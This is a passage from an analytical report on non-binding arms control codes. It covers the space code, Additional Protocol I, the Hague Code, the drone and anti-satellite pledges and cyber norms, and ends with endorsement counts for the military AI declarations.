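Marchisio judged that a General Assembly mandate had the most support. In *Dark Forces Awaken* (2017), Paul Meyer, a former Canadian disarmament ambassador, recounts that the EU did not seek one that autumn. The EU's envoy expressed regret and left the next step to others.

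Michael Krepon, an American arms control expert who supported the code, wrote an angry account of the meeting, *Space Code of Conduct Mugged in New York* (Arms Control Wonk, 2015). He accused Russia and China of using weak arguments to cause delay, but conceded that the critics were "exactly right" about the EU's failure to include them in the drafting. The EU had avoided the UN's disarmament forum because it feared the code would stall there, as a proposed treaty on nuclear material had for almost two decades.

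### Was the forum the real obstacle?

Some evidence suggests that some states objected to the code's content. Russia and China wanted a code that covered only peaceful uses of space, with no security provisions. They were also promoting their own treaty against placing weapons in space and submitted a new draft in June 2014. The United States objected that the treaty lacked verification and did not cover ground-based anti-satellite weapons. Irsten traces much of the Russian and Chinese criticism of the code to their support for this treaty. The EU tried to consult more widely after the Kiev meeting, but the main disagreements remained.

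The record of a UN expert group partly tests whether the sponsor was the problem. In 2013 the group, which had a Russian chair, agreed by consensus on a long list of voluntary measures for space. Meyer considers the EU's code consistent with that list, so Russia at least did not object to such measures in principle. But states could choose which measures to adopt, and by 2016 they had carried out perhaps one of the group's recommendations, a joint meeting of two General Assembly committees. Accepting the list required much less of a government than the EU's regular meetings and annual reports would have.

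The code's coverage of military activities was probably a more serious obstacle for Russia and China than either the forum or the self-defence clause. Many other governments had a real grievance about procedure, and African states wanted access to space technology and assurances that the code would not hold back newcomers. A UN mandate might have won some of these governments over, and the EU would then have learned how many opponents remained. The EU never sought one, so nobody can say how much support the code lost because of the choice of forum.

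Some states also distrusted the sponsors of the Russian and Chinese treaty. In 2014 Russia introduced a General Assembly resolution encouraging states to pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space. It passed by 126 votes to 4, with 46 abstentions. The EU objected that a promise not to be first could encourage governments to prepare weapons in case another state broke the pledge.

### How governments reached the Protocol of 1977

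Additional Protocol I, which covers much of the same ground as the Draft Rules, is the main example of a wider text that survived a heated dispute. The ICRC moved more slowly this time. In 1965 a Red Cross conference in Vienna asked it to keep developing humanitarian law, and in 1969 another in Istanbul asked it to draft new rules and consult government experts. Interest was also growing in the UN. In 1968 a human rights conference in Teheran recommended that the Secretary-General study whether new treaties were needed, and the General Assembly received two reports.

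In 1971 experts from 39 countries met for three weeks. Some complained that too few developing countries were present, so the ICRC held a larger meeting in 1972. More than 400 experts from 77 governments spent over four weeks on two draft protocols, one for wars between states and one for civil wars. The ICRC revised both, and Switzerland invited governments to Geneva to negotiate. Governments had played no such part in preparing the Draft Rules.

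### The dispute over liberation movements

The conference opened on 20 February 1974. The president of the ICRC told delegates that he hoped political problems would not delay their work, but an argument over invitations began at the next meeting. Many governments wanted to admit the Palestine Liberation Organization and movements fighting colonial rule, such as those in the Portuguese colonies. The Organization of African Unity's *Resolution on the Diplomatic Conference on Humanitarian Law* (1973) had already linked the revision of the law to the liberation movements' interests.

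The Swiss Federal Political Department's *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (1978) list 22 plenary meetings in the first session, including six on invitations and three on the rules of procedure, which had to wait until delegates decided who could take part. The conference let the liberation movements join its debates but not vote. It rejected an invitation to the Provisional Revolutionary Government, the communist rival to the government of South Vietnam, by 38 votes to 37, with 33 abstentions.

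The U.S. State Department's *Classified Report of the United States Delegation to the Diplomatic Conference* (1974) blames the other side for turning a humanitarian meeting into a political one. But it also describes how hard the Americans fought over invitations. They brought in a political officer from Paris, lobbied governments in their capitals, and made sure friendly delegations were in the room for the vote on Vietnam. The dispute took so much time partly because both sides cared about winning it.

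The committees had only two of nearly six weeks left to negotiate the text. The *Summary Records of Committee I* show that the committee did not meet until 7 March. It then took up Article 1, which defined the wars the Protocol would cover. Supporters of the liberation movements wanted to include wars against colonial rule, foreign occupation and racist regimes. They argued that peoples with a right to self-determination could fight for it, and that such wars were international. The United States and several allies replied that the law of war had always applied equally to both sides, whatever their cause, and that judging the cause would endanger the victims on the "unjust" side.

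The committee adopted the wider wording by 70 votes to 21, with 13 abstentions. Many delegations had refused to discuss other articles until it did. By the end of the session, the committees had approved only five complete articles out of more than 150, and the conference as a whole had approved none.

Work went faster afterwards. The finished protocols contained 130 articles, and the three later sessions lasted about thirty weeks in all, so the conference completed roughly four articles a week, compared with fewer than one a week in the first session. Any conference starts slowly, but one would expect this pattern if the dispute had mainly used up time. The delegates could recover because they had three more sessions, whereas the Red Cross commission in New Delhi had three days.

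The vote on Article 1 also contributed to the loss of interest in the protocol on civil wars, and extra time could not repair that damage. China's delegation now called the protocol unnecessary.

### What leaving out nuclear weapons cost

The Protocol does not mention nuclear weapons. According to declassified documents published by the National Security Archive (2023), a research group, the United States would not have joined the negotiations without an understanding that the new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons. This set aside the issue that had dominated New Delhi, so governments could agree on rules for bombing without deciding whether nuclear war was lawful.

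But the rules on attacks were general, and nothing in the text exempted nuclear attacks from them. During the talks, the Pentagon feared that others would read the Protocol as prohibiting nuclear use, according to the National Security Archive's *Negotiation of Additional Protocol I to the 1949 Geneva Conventions, 1974-1977*. The Draft Rules' limits on ordinary bombing had raised the same problem.

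NATO members spent much of 1978 debating whether the Protocol applied to nuclear weapons, which it did not mention. West German officials thought that several articles, including those on protecting civilians and taking precautions, arguably applied. They wanted a reservation, by which a state excludes or changes a treaty rule for itself. They feared that without one, West Germany might have to stop its allies from storing nuclear warheads on its territory. Britain and the United States objected that a reservation would concede that the Protocol covered nuclear weapons. They preferred that each government declare how it understood the text.

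West Germany gave way and drafted a declaration that the rules on weapons covered conventional weapons and did not "regulate or prohibit the use of nuclear weapons". Several allies planned similar statements. Denmark and Norway tried to avoid making one, and France said it would not join the Protocol.

The question came up again when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, reviewed the treaty and, in 1985, advised against ratification. They counted 23 reservations or understandings that the United States would need, covering 27 articles, and considered such a list too complicated for a reliable set of rules. Their *Review of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions* also warned that some countries would probably reject the American understanding on nuclear weapons.

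The United States stayed out of the Protocol mainly because of Article 1, rather than nuclear weapons. President Reagan, whose administration thought the article favoured terrorists, refused to seek ratification in January 1987. Hans-Peter Gasser, the ICRC's senior legal adviser, replied that the Protocol neither recognised terrorist groups nor made their acts legitimate. Reagan's attack nonetheless made ratification by a later president very unlikely.

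The American delegation had seen this danger in 1974. The U.S. State Department asked in its report whether negotiators could separate the clause on liberation wars so that a country could join the Protocol without accepting it. They did not separate it, and the Protocol lost more American support over that clause, which they had put to a vote, than over the subject they had left out.

The United States never joined the treaty, but it did accept much of the content. In 1987 a State Department lawyer, Michael Matheson, endorsed the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions. In 2013 the Obama administration said that plans for nuclear targeting must be consistent with the fundamental principles of the law of war. By then the United States had at least partly answered the question that negotiators had set aside in the 1970s.

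Leaving out nuclear weapons was one of several changes after New Delhi that may explain the Protocol's success. The ICRC had also involved government experts early, the conference had four sessions, and the Vietnam War had drawn attention to the suffering of civilians. The comparison with New Delhi shows that the Protocol could succeed without addressing nuclear weapons, but not whether leaving them out helped.

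### When setting a dispute aside works

Governments can set a dispute aside if both sides still want the rest of the agreement. Both sides wanted the rest of the Protocol because protecting civilians from conventional bombing was valuable whatever the law said about nuclear weapons. Each side also had to be able to accept a text that did not say whether the rules covered nuclear weapons. A government with nuclear weapons could declare that they were not covered, and its critics could continue to disagree.

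Drafters could have dropped the space code's disputed words on self-defence and lost almost nothing. The other dispute was over military activities, which Russia and China wanted to exclude. Excluding them would have removed what the code's supporters most valued, including the norm against destroying space objects, which Krepon thought could end one kind of anti-satellite test.

Leaving a dispute out of the text also works better when a government can formally record its own interpretation. NATO members spent months on their nuclear declarations, which let them support the Protocol without reopening the text but left the legal question unsettled.

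### When splitting the text works

Splitting a text lets governments finish the parts they agree on. The CCW is a general treaty with separate protocols for different weapons, so the lack of agreement on cluster munitions did not block the rules on mines. But the neglected part then needs its own sponsor. Mexico's sponsorship alone was not enough for cluster munitions, and a treaty banning them came 28 years after the CCW.

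Separating a disputed clause from the rest of a text is harder when the clause defines what the whole text covers. Article 1 of the Protocol determined which wars would count as international, and therefore whom all the other articles would protect. Negotiators could have made the clause optional, but its supporters would have lost most of what they wanted.

Meyer proposed a separate moratorium or ban on destructive anti-satellite tests. The American pledge of 2022 was similar. It dealt with one dangerous act and needed no agreement on a forum, on debris in general or on access to technology.

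### When moving to another forum works

States secured bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 by leaving a forum that requires consensus. UNIDIR's *Unacceptable Harm* recounts how the states that wanted to ban cluster munitions started a separate process in Oslo after the CCW's review conference. They completed the treaty text on 30 May 2008, and 94 countries had signed it by 4 December, according to Corsi's *Towards Peace Through Legal Innovation*.

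The United States, Russia and China opposed both treaties. In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) argues that the treaties nevertheless led quickly to international norms that stigmatised the weapons. This makes a new forum attractive when the willing states can do some good without the major powers. For example, a country that destroys its cluster munitions can no longer use them, whatever its neighbours do.

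The EU started outside the UN's negotiating bodies and still failed, so an independent forum is not enough. A space code depends more heavily on the states that stay out, because debris from one state's test can hit any other state's satellites. Krepon suggested that supporters begin following the EU's draft among themselves while talks continued in the UN. They could have exchanged information and held consultations, but their restraint would not have protected their satellites from the debris of a Russian or Chinese test.

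## Do states keep the codes they join?

Governments have endorsed voluntary codes on ballistic missiles, armed drones, anti-satellite tests and cyber operations. The oldest dates from 2002, so there is now a record of how states behaved after joining. No endorser has openly broken the anti-satellite pledge. Members of the missile code were slow to file their reports, but most now file them. The drone declaration requires so little that its endorsers could hardly break it. Several governments have accused others of violating the cyber norms. Much of the compliance across these codes came from states that had no wish to act otherwise.

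| | Hague Code (2002) | UN cyber norms (2015) | Drone declaration (2016) | Anti-satellite pledge (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 145 states (2026) | All UN members | 53 states (2017) | 38 states (January 2025) |
| Important absentees | China, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan | None | China, France, Israel, Russia | China, India, Russia |
| Main duties | Report on missile programmes each year and announce launches | Spare critical infrastructure, help other states | Export responsibly, work on standards | Do not destroy satellites in missile tests |
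| What outsiders can check | Little, because reports are confidential | Some breaches, often years later | Almost nothing | Nearly every breach |
| Record | Patchy, then better | Repeated accusations of breaches | No published standards | No known breach |

### What members of the Hague Code promise

The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation grew out of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their controls on missile exports. They circulated a draft in October 2000. The EU then took the lead and brought other governments into the talks, the Arms Control Association reported when states adopted the Code. Membership has risen from 93 states to 145. In 2023 the members included every European state but only three of the fifteen in the Middle East, according to Brockmann's *Arms control, non-proliferation and use of missiles*.

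Members of the Hague Code of Conduct may own ballistic missiles, but they promise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying those that could carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Their duties to share information are more exact. Each member is expected to send the others a yearly declaration on its missile and space-launch programmes. Before a launch, it is also expected to send a notice giving the general class of the missile or rocket, the planned time window, the launch area and the direction of flight. Austria runs a restricted website for these messages. Brockmann and Héau note in *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* that nobody verifies what members submit and that the filing rates are not public.

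The available figures on annual declarations under the Hague Code of Conduct (HCoC) come from the Code's supporters. *The HCoC at Twenty* (Maitre and Meyzonnade, 2022), written for an EU-funded project that promotes the Code, reports that about a third of members filed a declaration in 2005 and more than two thirds did a few years later. Members had introduced a simplified form in 2004 for states with nothing to declare. The paper calls the current rate for states with missiles or space launchers "perfectly satisfactory" but gives no number.

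Most members have nothing to declare. Brockmann and Héau put the number of states with ballistic missiles in 2022 at 27 or more, and at least four of those were outside the Code. That leaves around two dozen of the 143 members at the time with missiles and about 120 without. A few of the 120 have satellite launches to announce. For the rest, the declaration takes an official a few minutes, but a large share of them failed to send it for years. They had no missiles to hide, so the cause was probably busy or understaffed ministries.

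### Russia stops its launch notices

On 1 January 2008 Russia stopped sending launch notices to the other members of the Code, after four years of sending them. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Halts Missile Launch Notices* cites foreign officials who described two Russian complaints. The other members had refused to make reports and notices more optional, which Moscow thought might attract states such as China and India, and some members were not sending notices themselves. The United States had never sent one through the Code. It had said in 2002 that it would start once a joint American-Russian data centre opened, but disputes over tax and liability delayed the centre for years.

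In May 2010 the United States told the other members that it would announce its civilian space launches and most of its long-range missile tests, but did not say which tests it would leave out. According to an Associated Press report in Arab News, diplomats expected Russia to resume its own notices. Both countries now send notices through the Code as well as directly to each other.

The sequence resembles the repeated games described earlier, in which each side withdraws restraint to punish the other. But Russia's suspension put little direct pressure on Washington, because the two governments kept exchanging notices of long-range missile launches under a 1988 agreement. It was the other members who lost the information. The United States also had its own reasons to act in 2010, since it had just signed a nuclear treaty with Russia and wanted the Senate to ratify it. The episode is good evidence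 that Russia's compliance depended on what the United States did, but weaker evidence that Russia's suspension changed American policy.

### A missile code during a missile war

Members of the Code kept exchanging information, including notices of test launches, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and Russia stayed in the Code. Their annual meeting in May 2022 ended a day early because they could not agree whether their public statement should mention the invasion. They could not agree on a statement in 2023 either, and one member, probably Russia, also blocked a summary by the chair. Members did agree on a press release at the 2026 meeting, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026).

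This is the best sign that major powers value the notices. A notice helps prevent other states from mistaking a missile test for an attack, which protects the launching state as much as anyone else. As in the assurance game, Russia and the United States gain from sending notices even when they distrust each other.

The notices cover tests, however, and the Code does not require them for strikes. Maitre (2024), in *The HCoC and the Use of Ballistic Missiles in Conflict*, counts more than 500 ballistic missiles that Russia had fired at Ukraine by December 2024. Russia could fire all of them without breaking the reporting rules. The Code's phrase "maximum possible restraint" is too vague to determine whether Russia complied with it.

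Russia had more to lose by keeping one of the Code's less familiar clauses, in which members undertake not to assist missile programmes in countries that might be developing weapons of mass destruction in violation of international norms (text reprinted by SIPRI). North Korea has supplied Russia with ballistic missiles since 2023, and Brockmann reports indications that Russia may have begun closer cooperation with North Korea and Iran on missile and space-launch technology in return. If Russia did help North Korea's programme, it broke the clause when keeping it would have meant giving up weapons in wartime. The Code has no body that could investigate. The EU condemned the Russian-North Korean trade at the May 2026 meeting (EEAS, *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting*, 2026), and Russia remained a member.

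The Code's effect on the spread of missiles is just as hard to show. The number of states with ballistic missiles fell from 34 in 2002 to at least 27 in 2022, but many of the states that gave them up were retiring old Soviet missiles. Over the same period, the number with cruise missiles, which the Code does not cover, rose from 3 to at least 25. Several members have proposed adding cruise missiles to the Code, without success.

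### Launch notices from a state outside the Code

China has never joined, but it sends some notices. It has exchanged them with Russia under a 2009 agreement, and it informed some countries before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024. It has refused a formal arrangement with the United States because it worries about operational security and intelligence gathering, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Mitigating Miscalculation*.

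In July 2026 China fired a submarine-launched missile that landed about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. Australia, Japan and New Zealand said they had received notice. The United States complained that the notice came only a few hours before the test and contained too little detail. On 11 August the United States and forty other governments called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Foreign Ministry, lists the same details that the Hague Code requires.

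The demand for 24 hours' notice went beyond the Code, which sets no deadline and does not firmly define which missiles it covers. *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (nonproliferation.eu, 2026) recounts that China's ambassador called the statement political and said that neither the Code nor China's past notices bound China to anything. China was right that it was not bound. A member that gave a few hours' notice would arguably have met the Code's wording too, so membership might have changed China's conduct very little on this occasion. But it would have obliged China to notify all the other members every time.

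Support for the Code appears wider in General Assembly votes than in its membership. In December 2024, states backed it by 172 votes to 2, with 10 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *The Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, 2024). At least 27 of the states that voted in favour had not joined the Code, and voting for it requires even less of a government than making a declaration.

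### The armed drone declaration

On 5 October 2016 the United States and 44 other countries published a one-page declaration on exporting and using armed drones. Forty-eight countries had joined by the end of the month, and 53 by the following September. Jensen (2016), in *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*, noted that two major suppliers, China and Israel, and two important buyers, France and the United Arab Emirates, were absent. Russia and Brazil also stayed out.

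The declaration sets out five general principles on armed drones. Endorsers agree that international law applies to the drones, that states should export them responsibly and consider the buyer's record, and that exporters should be open about their sales. They also commit to further talks. According to the preamble, a state "may already have laws and policies in place" for these purposes (CNAS, *Joint Declaration for the Export and Subsequent Use*, 2016).

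It is hard to think of a sale that would clearly violate the principles in the U.S. declaration on drone use. They don't name forbidden buyers, specify types of drone or set a form for reporting exports. Rachel Stohl, an arms trade specialist at the Stimson Center, called the effort laudable but said it "does not go far enough" to make the standards meaningful (Stimson Center, *Rachel Stohl quoted in Sputnik News on U.S. declaration on drone use*).

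The State Department presented the declaration as a first step. Its spokesman said that endorsers and other interested states would start meeting in spring 2017 to work out specific standards, according to the announcement quoted in AIN's *U.S., Other Nations Sign Declaration on Armed Drone Exports* (2016). In September 2017, a group of nineteen civil society organisations published their concerns about this process, which Just Security's *Global Group of Civil Society Organizations Raise Concerns* reported. They wanted the standards to contain commitments "and not just principles" and a way to review whether endorsers kept them, according to the copy Amnesty International published.

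No agreed standards seem to have followed the declaration, at least in public. Meanwhile, the trade grew. China sold armed drones to several Middle Eastern and African governments, and Turkish drones were used in combat in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and later Ukraine. In July 2020 the United States relaxed its own policy to make large, slow-flying drones easier to sell. Iran, which had not endorsed the declaration, shipped attack drones to Russia in large numbers from 2022 and helped Russia build its own. In one night in May 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv and the surrounding region with about 600 drones, by the EU's count.

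None of this shows that an endorser broke its commitments. The declaration was unlikely to affect the most consequential sales, because several of the governments making them had not endorsed it. The United States, its sponsor, also changed its policy. It had drafted the text to set terms for a market in which other sellers were less cautious, but by 2020 it was more worried about losing customers to China. If the declaration had contained specific standards, that change would have been a visible breach, or at least an embarrassment.

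### The pledge not to blow up satellites

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and hits a satellite without going into orbit first. In November 2021 Russia tested one on its own satellite, creating more than 1,800 pieces of debris large enough to track. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to run destructive tests of such missiles.

By January 2025, 37 other countries had made the same pledge, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* (2025). Only the United States, Russia, China and India have ever carried out such a test, and the last three have made no pledge. So 37 of the 38 pledges came from states that had never carried out a test. Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests* made the same observation in 2022, when only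 seven countries had pledged.

The General Assembly called on all states to make the pledge in December 2022, by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained. Six months later, a White House official described the vote as a strong base of support, though campaigners were still trying to turn votes into pledges, according to SpaceNews (2023). About one in four of the states that voted for the resolution has made the pledge. Hardly any of the others could build the weapon, so they were probably not trying to keep their options open. Many may have seen no point in making a formal promise about it.

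#### How much the United States gave up

The United States gave something up by making the pledge, because it had the weapon. It destroyed one of its satellites with an air-launched missile in 1985 and another with a modified missile-defence interceptor in 2008, but had not destroyed any since. The pledge "solidifies what has been implicit U.S. policy since 2008", according to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022). The United States had also never announced a plan after the Cold War to deploy a weapon designed to destroy satellites.

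The wording also leaves room to develop the weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the pledge does not rule out tests that destroy nothing, and the Secure World Foundation adds that a state could still use the weapon in a war. The Pentagon strongly supported the pledge because the United States relies heavily on satellites that debris could damage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* reaches a similar judgement about every state that has run such tests. If these assessments are right, the United States gave up a small advantage it did not want to use, in the hope that its rivals would do the same.

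#### Why breaches would be easy to see

The State Department called the pledge "verifiable and attributable by many parties," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). Early-warning satellites can detect the rocket launch that begins a destructive test, and radars in several countries can track the debris it leaves. China's January 2007 test produced over 3,500 trackable pieces, and more than 2,500 were still in orbit eighteen years later. The United States publicly blamed Russia for the November 2021 test on the day it happened.

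The pledge is also easy to check because it covers so little. An observer only has to establish that a missile fired from below orbit destroyed a satellite, and which country launched it. The pledge leaves out jamming, lasers, cyberattacks on satellites and weapons that manoeuvre in orbit, and is far narrower than the EU's abandoned space code.

Military competition has moved into areas the pledge does not cover. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) describes thirteen countries developing ways to interfere with satellites and finds that only non-destructive methods have been used in wars. China may have a new direct-ascent interceptor. The United States plans to put missile-defence interceptors in orbit, and Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, warns that other states would see them as possible anti-satellite weapons. An interceptor in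 orbit is not a direct-ascent missile, so the United States could test one without breaking its pledge.

#### Has the pledge prevented any tests?

The foundation's latest report, which runs to the end of February 2026, records no destructive anti-satellite test since November 2021. States carried out sixteen such tests between 1968 and 2021, or about one every three years, so a gap of just over four years could easily have happened without a pledge. There were no destructive tests for eleven years between the American shot of 2008 and India's test of 2019. China, India and Russia have also refrained since 2021 without making a pledge.

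American support for the pledge has outlasted the administration that made it. In June 2025 the *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the UN's committee on the peaceful uses of space called on all states to refrain from destructive tests. At the General Assembly that October, the United States (2025) argued for non-binding measures in space but did not mention the pledge. American support will face a more serious challenge if one of the three other testing states destroys a satellite again, or if an American programme needs a destructive test.

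### The cyber norms that everyone accepted

Experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, wrote the UN's eleven norms on information technology. Most concern cooperation, such as answering requests for help and reporting software flaws responsibly. Under three of them, a state should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, harm the teams that respond to cyber emergencies, or knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful cyber operations.

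The General Assembly endorsed the norms on 23 December 2015. On the same day hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine and cost companies around the world billions of dollars. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks and others. Russia has denied responsibility for all the attacks.

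The Ukrainian power cut closely matches what the norms rule out, but three things protect a government that carries out such an attack. First, it can deny the act, and proof may take years to appear. The accusation in this case took nearly five years, while the one over the Russian missile test took a single day. Second, the norm on infrastructure covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so an accused state can still dispute the law after losing the argument about the facts. Third, the norm concerns damage, and it is unclear whether that includes preparing to cause damage. In February 2024 American agencies and several allies said that Chinese state hackers had gained access to American energy, water and transport systems, apparently to disrupt them in a future crisis. China denied it. If the accusation is true, the hackers had not yet disrupted those systems.

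Universal acceptance gave accusers a shared text to cite, and they have cited it often. The accused governments have denied the acts rather than argued that the norms do not apply to them. States responded similarly after 1923, when they defended particular air raids instead of claiming a right to bomb civilians. These responses suggest that the norms have some standing, but they do not show that the norms have stopped any attacks. Most of the existing restraint may come from fear of retaliation.

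Governments have kept the process going through all this. An expert group failed to agree in 2017, partly over how self-defence and the law of war apply to cyber operations, but two UN groups reaffirmed the eleven norms in 2021. Reaching Critical Will records that a General Assembly committee adopted the resolution on the latest working group without a vote in 2024. In July 2025 that group agreed to set up a permanent forum. The accused states and their accusers all joined the consensus. A government with an active hacking programme gives up almost nothing by continuing to take part in talks.

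### The Tallinn Manual, a code without signatures

NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn invited about twenty legal scholars, led by the American lawyer Michael Schmitt, to set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. They published 95 rules on cyber warfare in 2013. A second edition in 2017 expanded these to 154 and added chapters on peacetime. Almost all the experts behind the first edition came from Western countries, while the second group included members from China, Belarus, Japan and Thailand. More than fifty governments took part in consultations on the second draft.

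The *Tallinn Manual* is an expert draft like the air rules of 1923, except that nobody intended it to become a treaty. States cannot endorse it, so its supporters cannot be counted. Its influence shows in the papers that governments have published since about 2018 on how they interpret the law. Many of these papers address the manual's questions one by one, and some cite it directly, as Germany's did in 2021.

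States do not always accept the Tallinn Manual's reading of international law. The manual treats sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can violate even if it falls short of force or coercion. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, rejected that view. France went further than the manual in 2019 and claimed that any state cyberattack on its systems violates its sovereignty, whereas the manual's experts had looked for some minimum effect. The Netherlands and Germany broadly sided with the experts.

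The manual has shaped what governments argue about more than what they conclude. Their position papers may still help to show what states accept as customary law, but they provide little evidence of how states act. A government can publish a careful legal position while its intelligence service does something else, and states dispute the rules on sovereignty partly because they want freedom to run their own operations.

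### Keeping a code and never wanting to break it

High compliance may only mean that a code requires little. There is better evidence that a code influences a state when the state could have broken it but gave up something useful to comply.

Most compliance in these cases does not show that the codes changed what states did. Thirty-seven states that pledged not to destroy satellites in missile tests had never destroyed one before and have not done so since. About 120 members of the Hague Code do not have the missiles it covers. An exporter could endorse the drone declaration without changing its export law.

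Three pieces of evidence are stronger. The United States began to announce missile launches through the Code in 2010 after eight years of refusing, although it reserved the right to omit some. Russia kept sending notices after 2022, while withdrawing from other arms control arrangements. The United States also turned its unannounced practice of not testing into a public promise, which makes it somewhat harder for a later administration to resume tests. In each case the state changed its conduct or maintained it under strain, but it gave up little. Launch notices reveal little that a rival's satellites would not detect within minutes.

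States appear less likely to keep a code when doing so means giving up something useful. Governments have accused Russia of damaging power grids and of trading missile technology with North Korea, each during a conflict in which the forbidden act was useful. The United States loosened its drone policy once sales were at stake. No case here involves a state that clearly wanted a valuable weapon, could have used it without much risk of exposure, and held back because of a voluntary code. Such restraint would be hard for an outsider to observe, so its absence from the record does not prove that it never happens.

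### What the four cases suggest about motives

The more specific a code is, the harder it should be to win over the main users of the weapon. The anti-satellite pledge fits this pattern, since three of the four states that have run such a test refused to join the pledge. So does the cyber text, which was vague and which everyone accepted. But China, Israel and Russia declined the drone declaration, which was also very vague. Vagueness helps to attract major powers, but it is not enough to ensure that they join.

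States that endorse a code reliably keep easy promises to refrain from something, because doing nothing is enough, but they are much less reliable about promises to act, even when acting takes little effort. For years a majority of the Hague Code's members failed to submit a short annual form, even though most had nothing to hide. A simpler form, an official in Vienna to receive it and annual meetings seem to have done more to increase submissions than any appeal to principle could.

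Reciprocity mattered most clearly in 2008, when Russia suspended its notices and cited the United States as a reason. China's preference for bilateral exchanges with Russia also suggests that reciprocity matters. But some states join for reasons unrelated to a rival's restraint. India joined the Hague Code in June 2016, the same month it was admitted to the Missile Technology Control Regime. Joining the Code was an easy way for India to show that it belonged in the regime.

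The United States sponsored codes that closely followed its own practice, both on anti-satellite tests and on drones. Some evidence also suggests that governments vote on the sponsor as well as the text. In 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on transparency in space by 173 votes to 3, according to the United Nations, with Israel, Ukraine and the United States voting against. The resolution supported the kind of voluntary measures that the United States says it wants, but Russia has long sponsored it, and Ukraine's vote is hard to explain except by Russia's sponsorship.

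The evidence on follow-up is more mixed than expected. Endorsers of the drone declaration accepted principles but never published standards, and the Hague Code's members have refused to extend or define its scope. But 145 states accepted the Code's annual reports and meetings from the start, and every UN member went along with a permanent cyber forum. Little in these four records suggests that governments resisted follow-up because they feared a binding ban. They seem to have minded being held to details, so they could easily accept regular meetings that produced none.

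## Why have fewer states signed the latest military AI declaration?

On 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a non-binding text on military AI. A similar text had received 61 endorsements in Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed the Seoul text but not the new one, and China endorsed neither. A change in American policy explains the US refusal better than the text's wording does. It is harder to explain why at least seventeen other governments that supported the Seoul text have not supported the new one.

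### From The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. The summit produced a 25-point Call to Action (REAIM, 2023), which mostly lists things its endorsers recognise, such as the danger of adopting AI without enough testing. It contains few requests to states beyond developing national frameworks and sharing what they learn. More than 50 states endorsed it, and Courthouse News reported that 20 others at the summit had not.

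Accounts differ on whether China endorsed the declaration. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, it did not. But Courthouse News listed China as a signer at the time, and *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, also lists it as one.

The United States announced its own declaration at the same summit. No other government publicly endorsed the first version, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). Some governments disliked a passage on AI in nuclear command and control because they thought it legitimised nuclear weapons, according to Palayer and Bruun's *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The first version also asked endorsers to discuss how to apply its practices to their exports of military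 AI, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* shows. The revised version of November 2023 contained neither passage.

Thirty-two states had endorsed the revised declaration by 1 November 2023. On 13 November the U.S. State Department (2023) announced 45 endorsers besides the United States, and Defense.info's *The U.S. Department of Defense and AI* gives a total of 47 later that month. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives a total of 54 in March 2024. The total was 58 at the end of that year. New endorsements had therefore nearly stopped before the administration that wrote the declaration left office.

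Support rose from zero to 45 states after the disputed nuclear passage was removed, but the removal may not explain the increase. The first version was new when no states had joined it, and Washington then had nine months to find supporters. The next REAIM text also suggests that nuclear wording need not put governments off.

In September 2024, 96 countries attended the second summit, in Seoul. The summit issued a 20-point Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024), which called for human control over all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". That phrase may have reassured governments that had feared legitimising the weapons. *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korean press report, puts the number of endorsers at 61, including the United States, Britain and France. Palayer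 and Bruun later counted 63. China, India and Israel attended but declined to endorse the Blueprint. Because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the organisers did not invite it.

REAIM (2026) issued a text called Pathways to Action at the third summit, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Five more states had endorsed it by 26 February, and by July the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) had reached 45.

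| Text | First count | Later count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague Call to Action (February 2023) | More than 50 | – | Endorsed | Endorsed, by most accounts |
| US Political Declaration (November 2023) | 32 | 58 (December 2024) | Author | Did not endorse |
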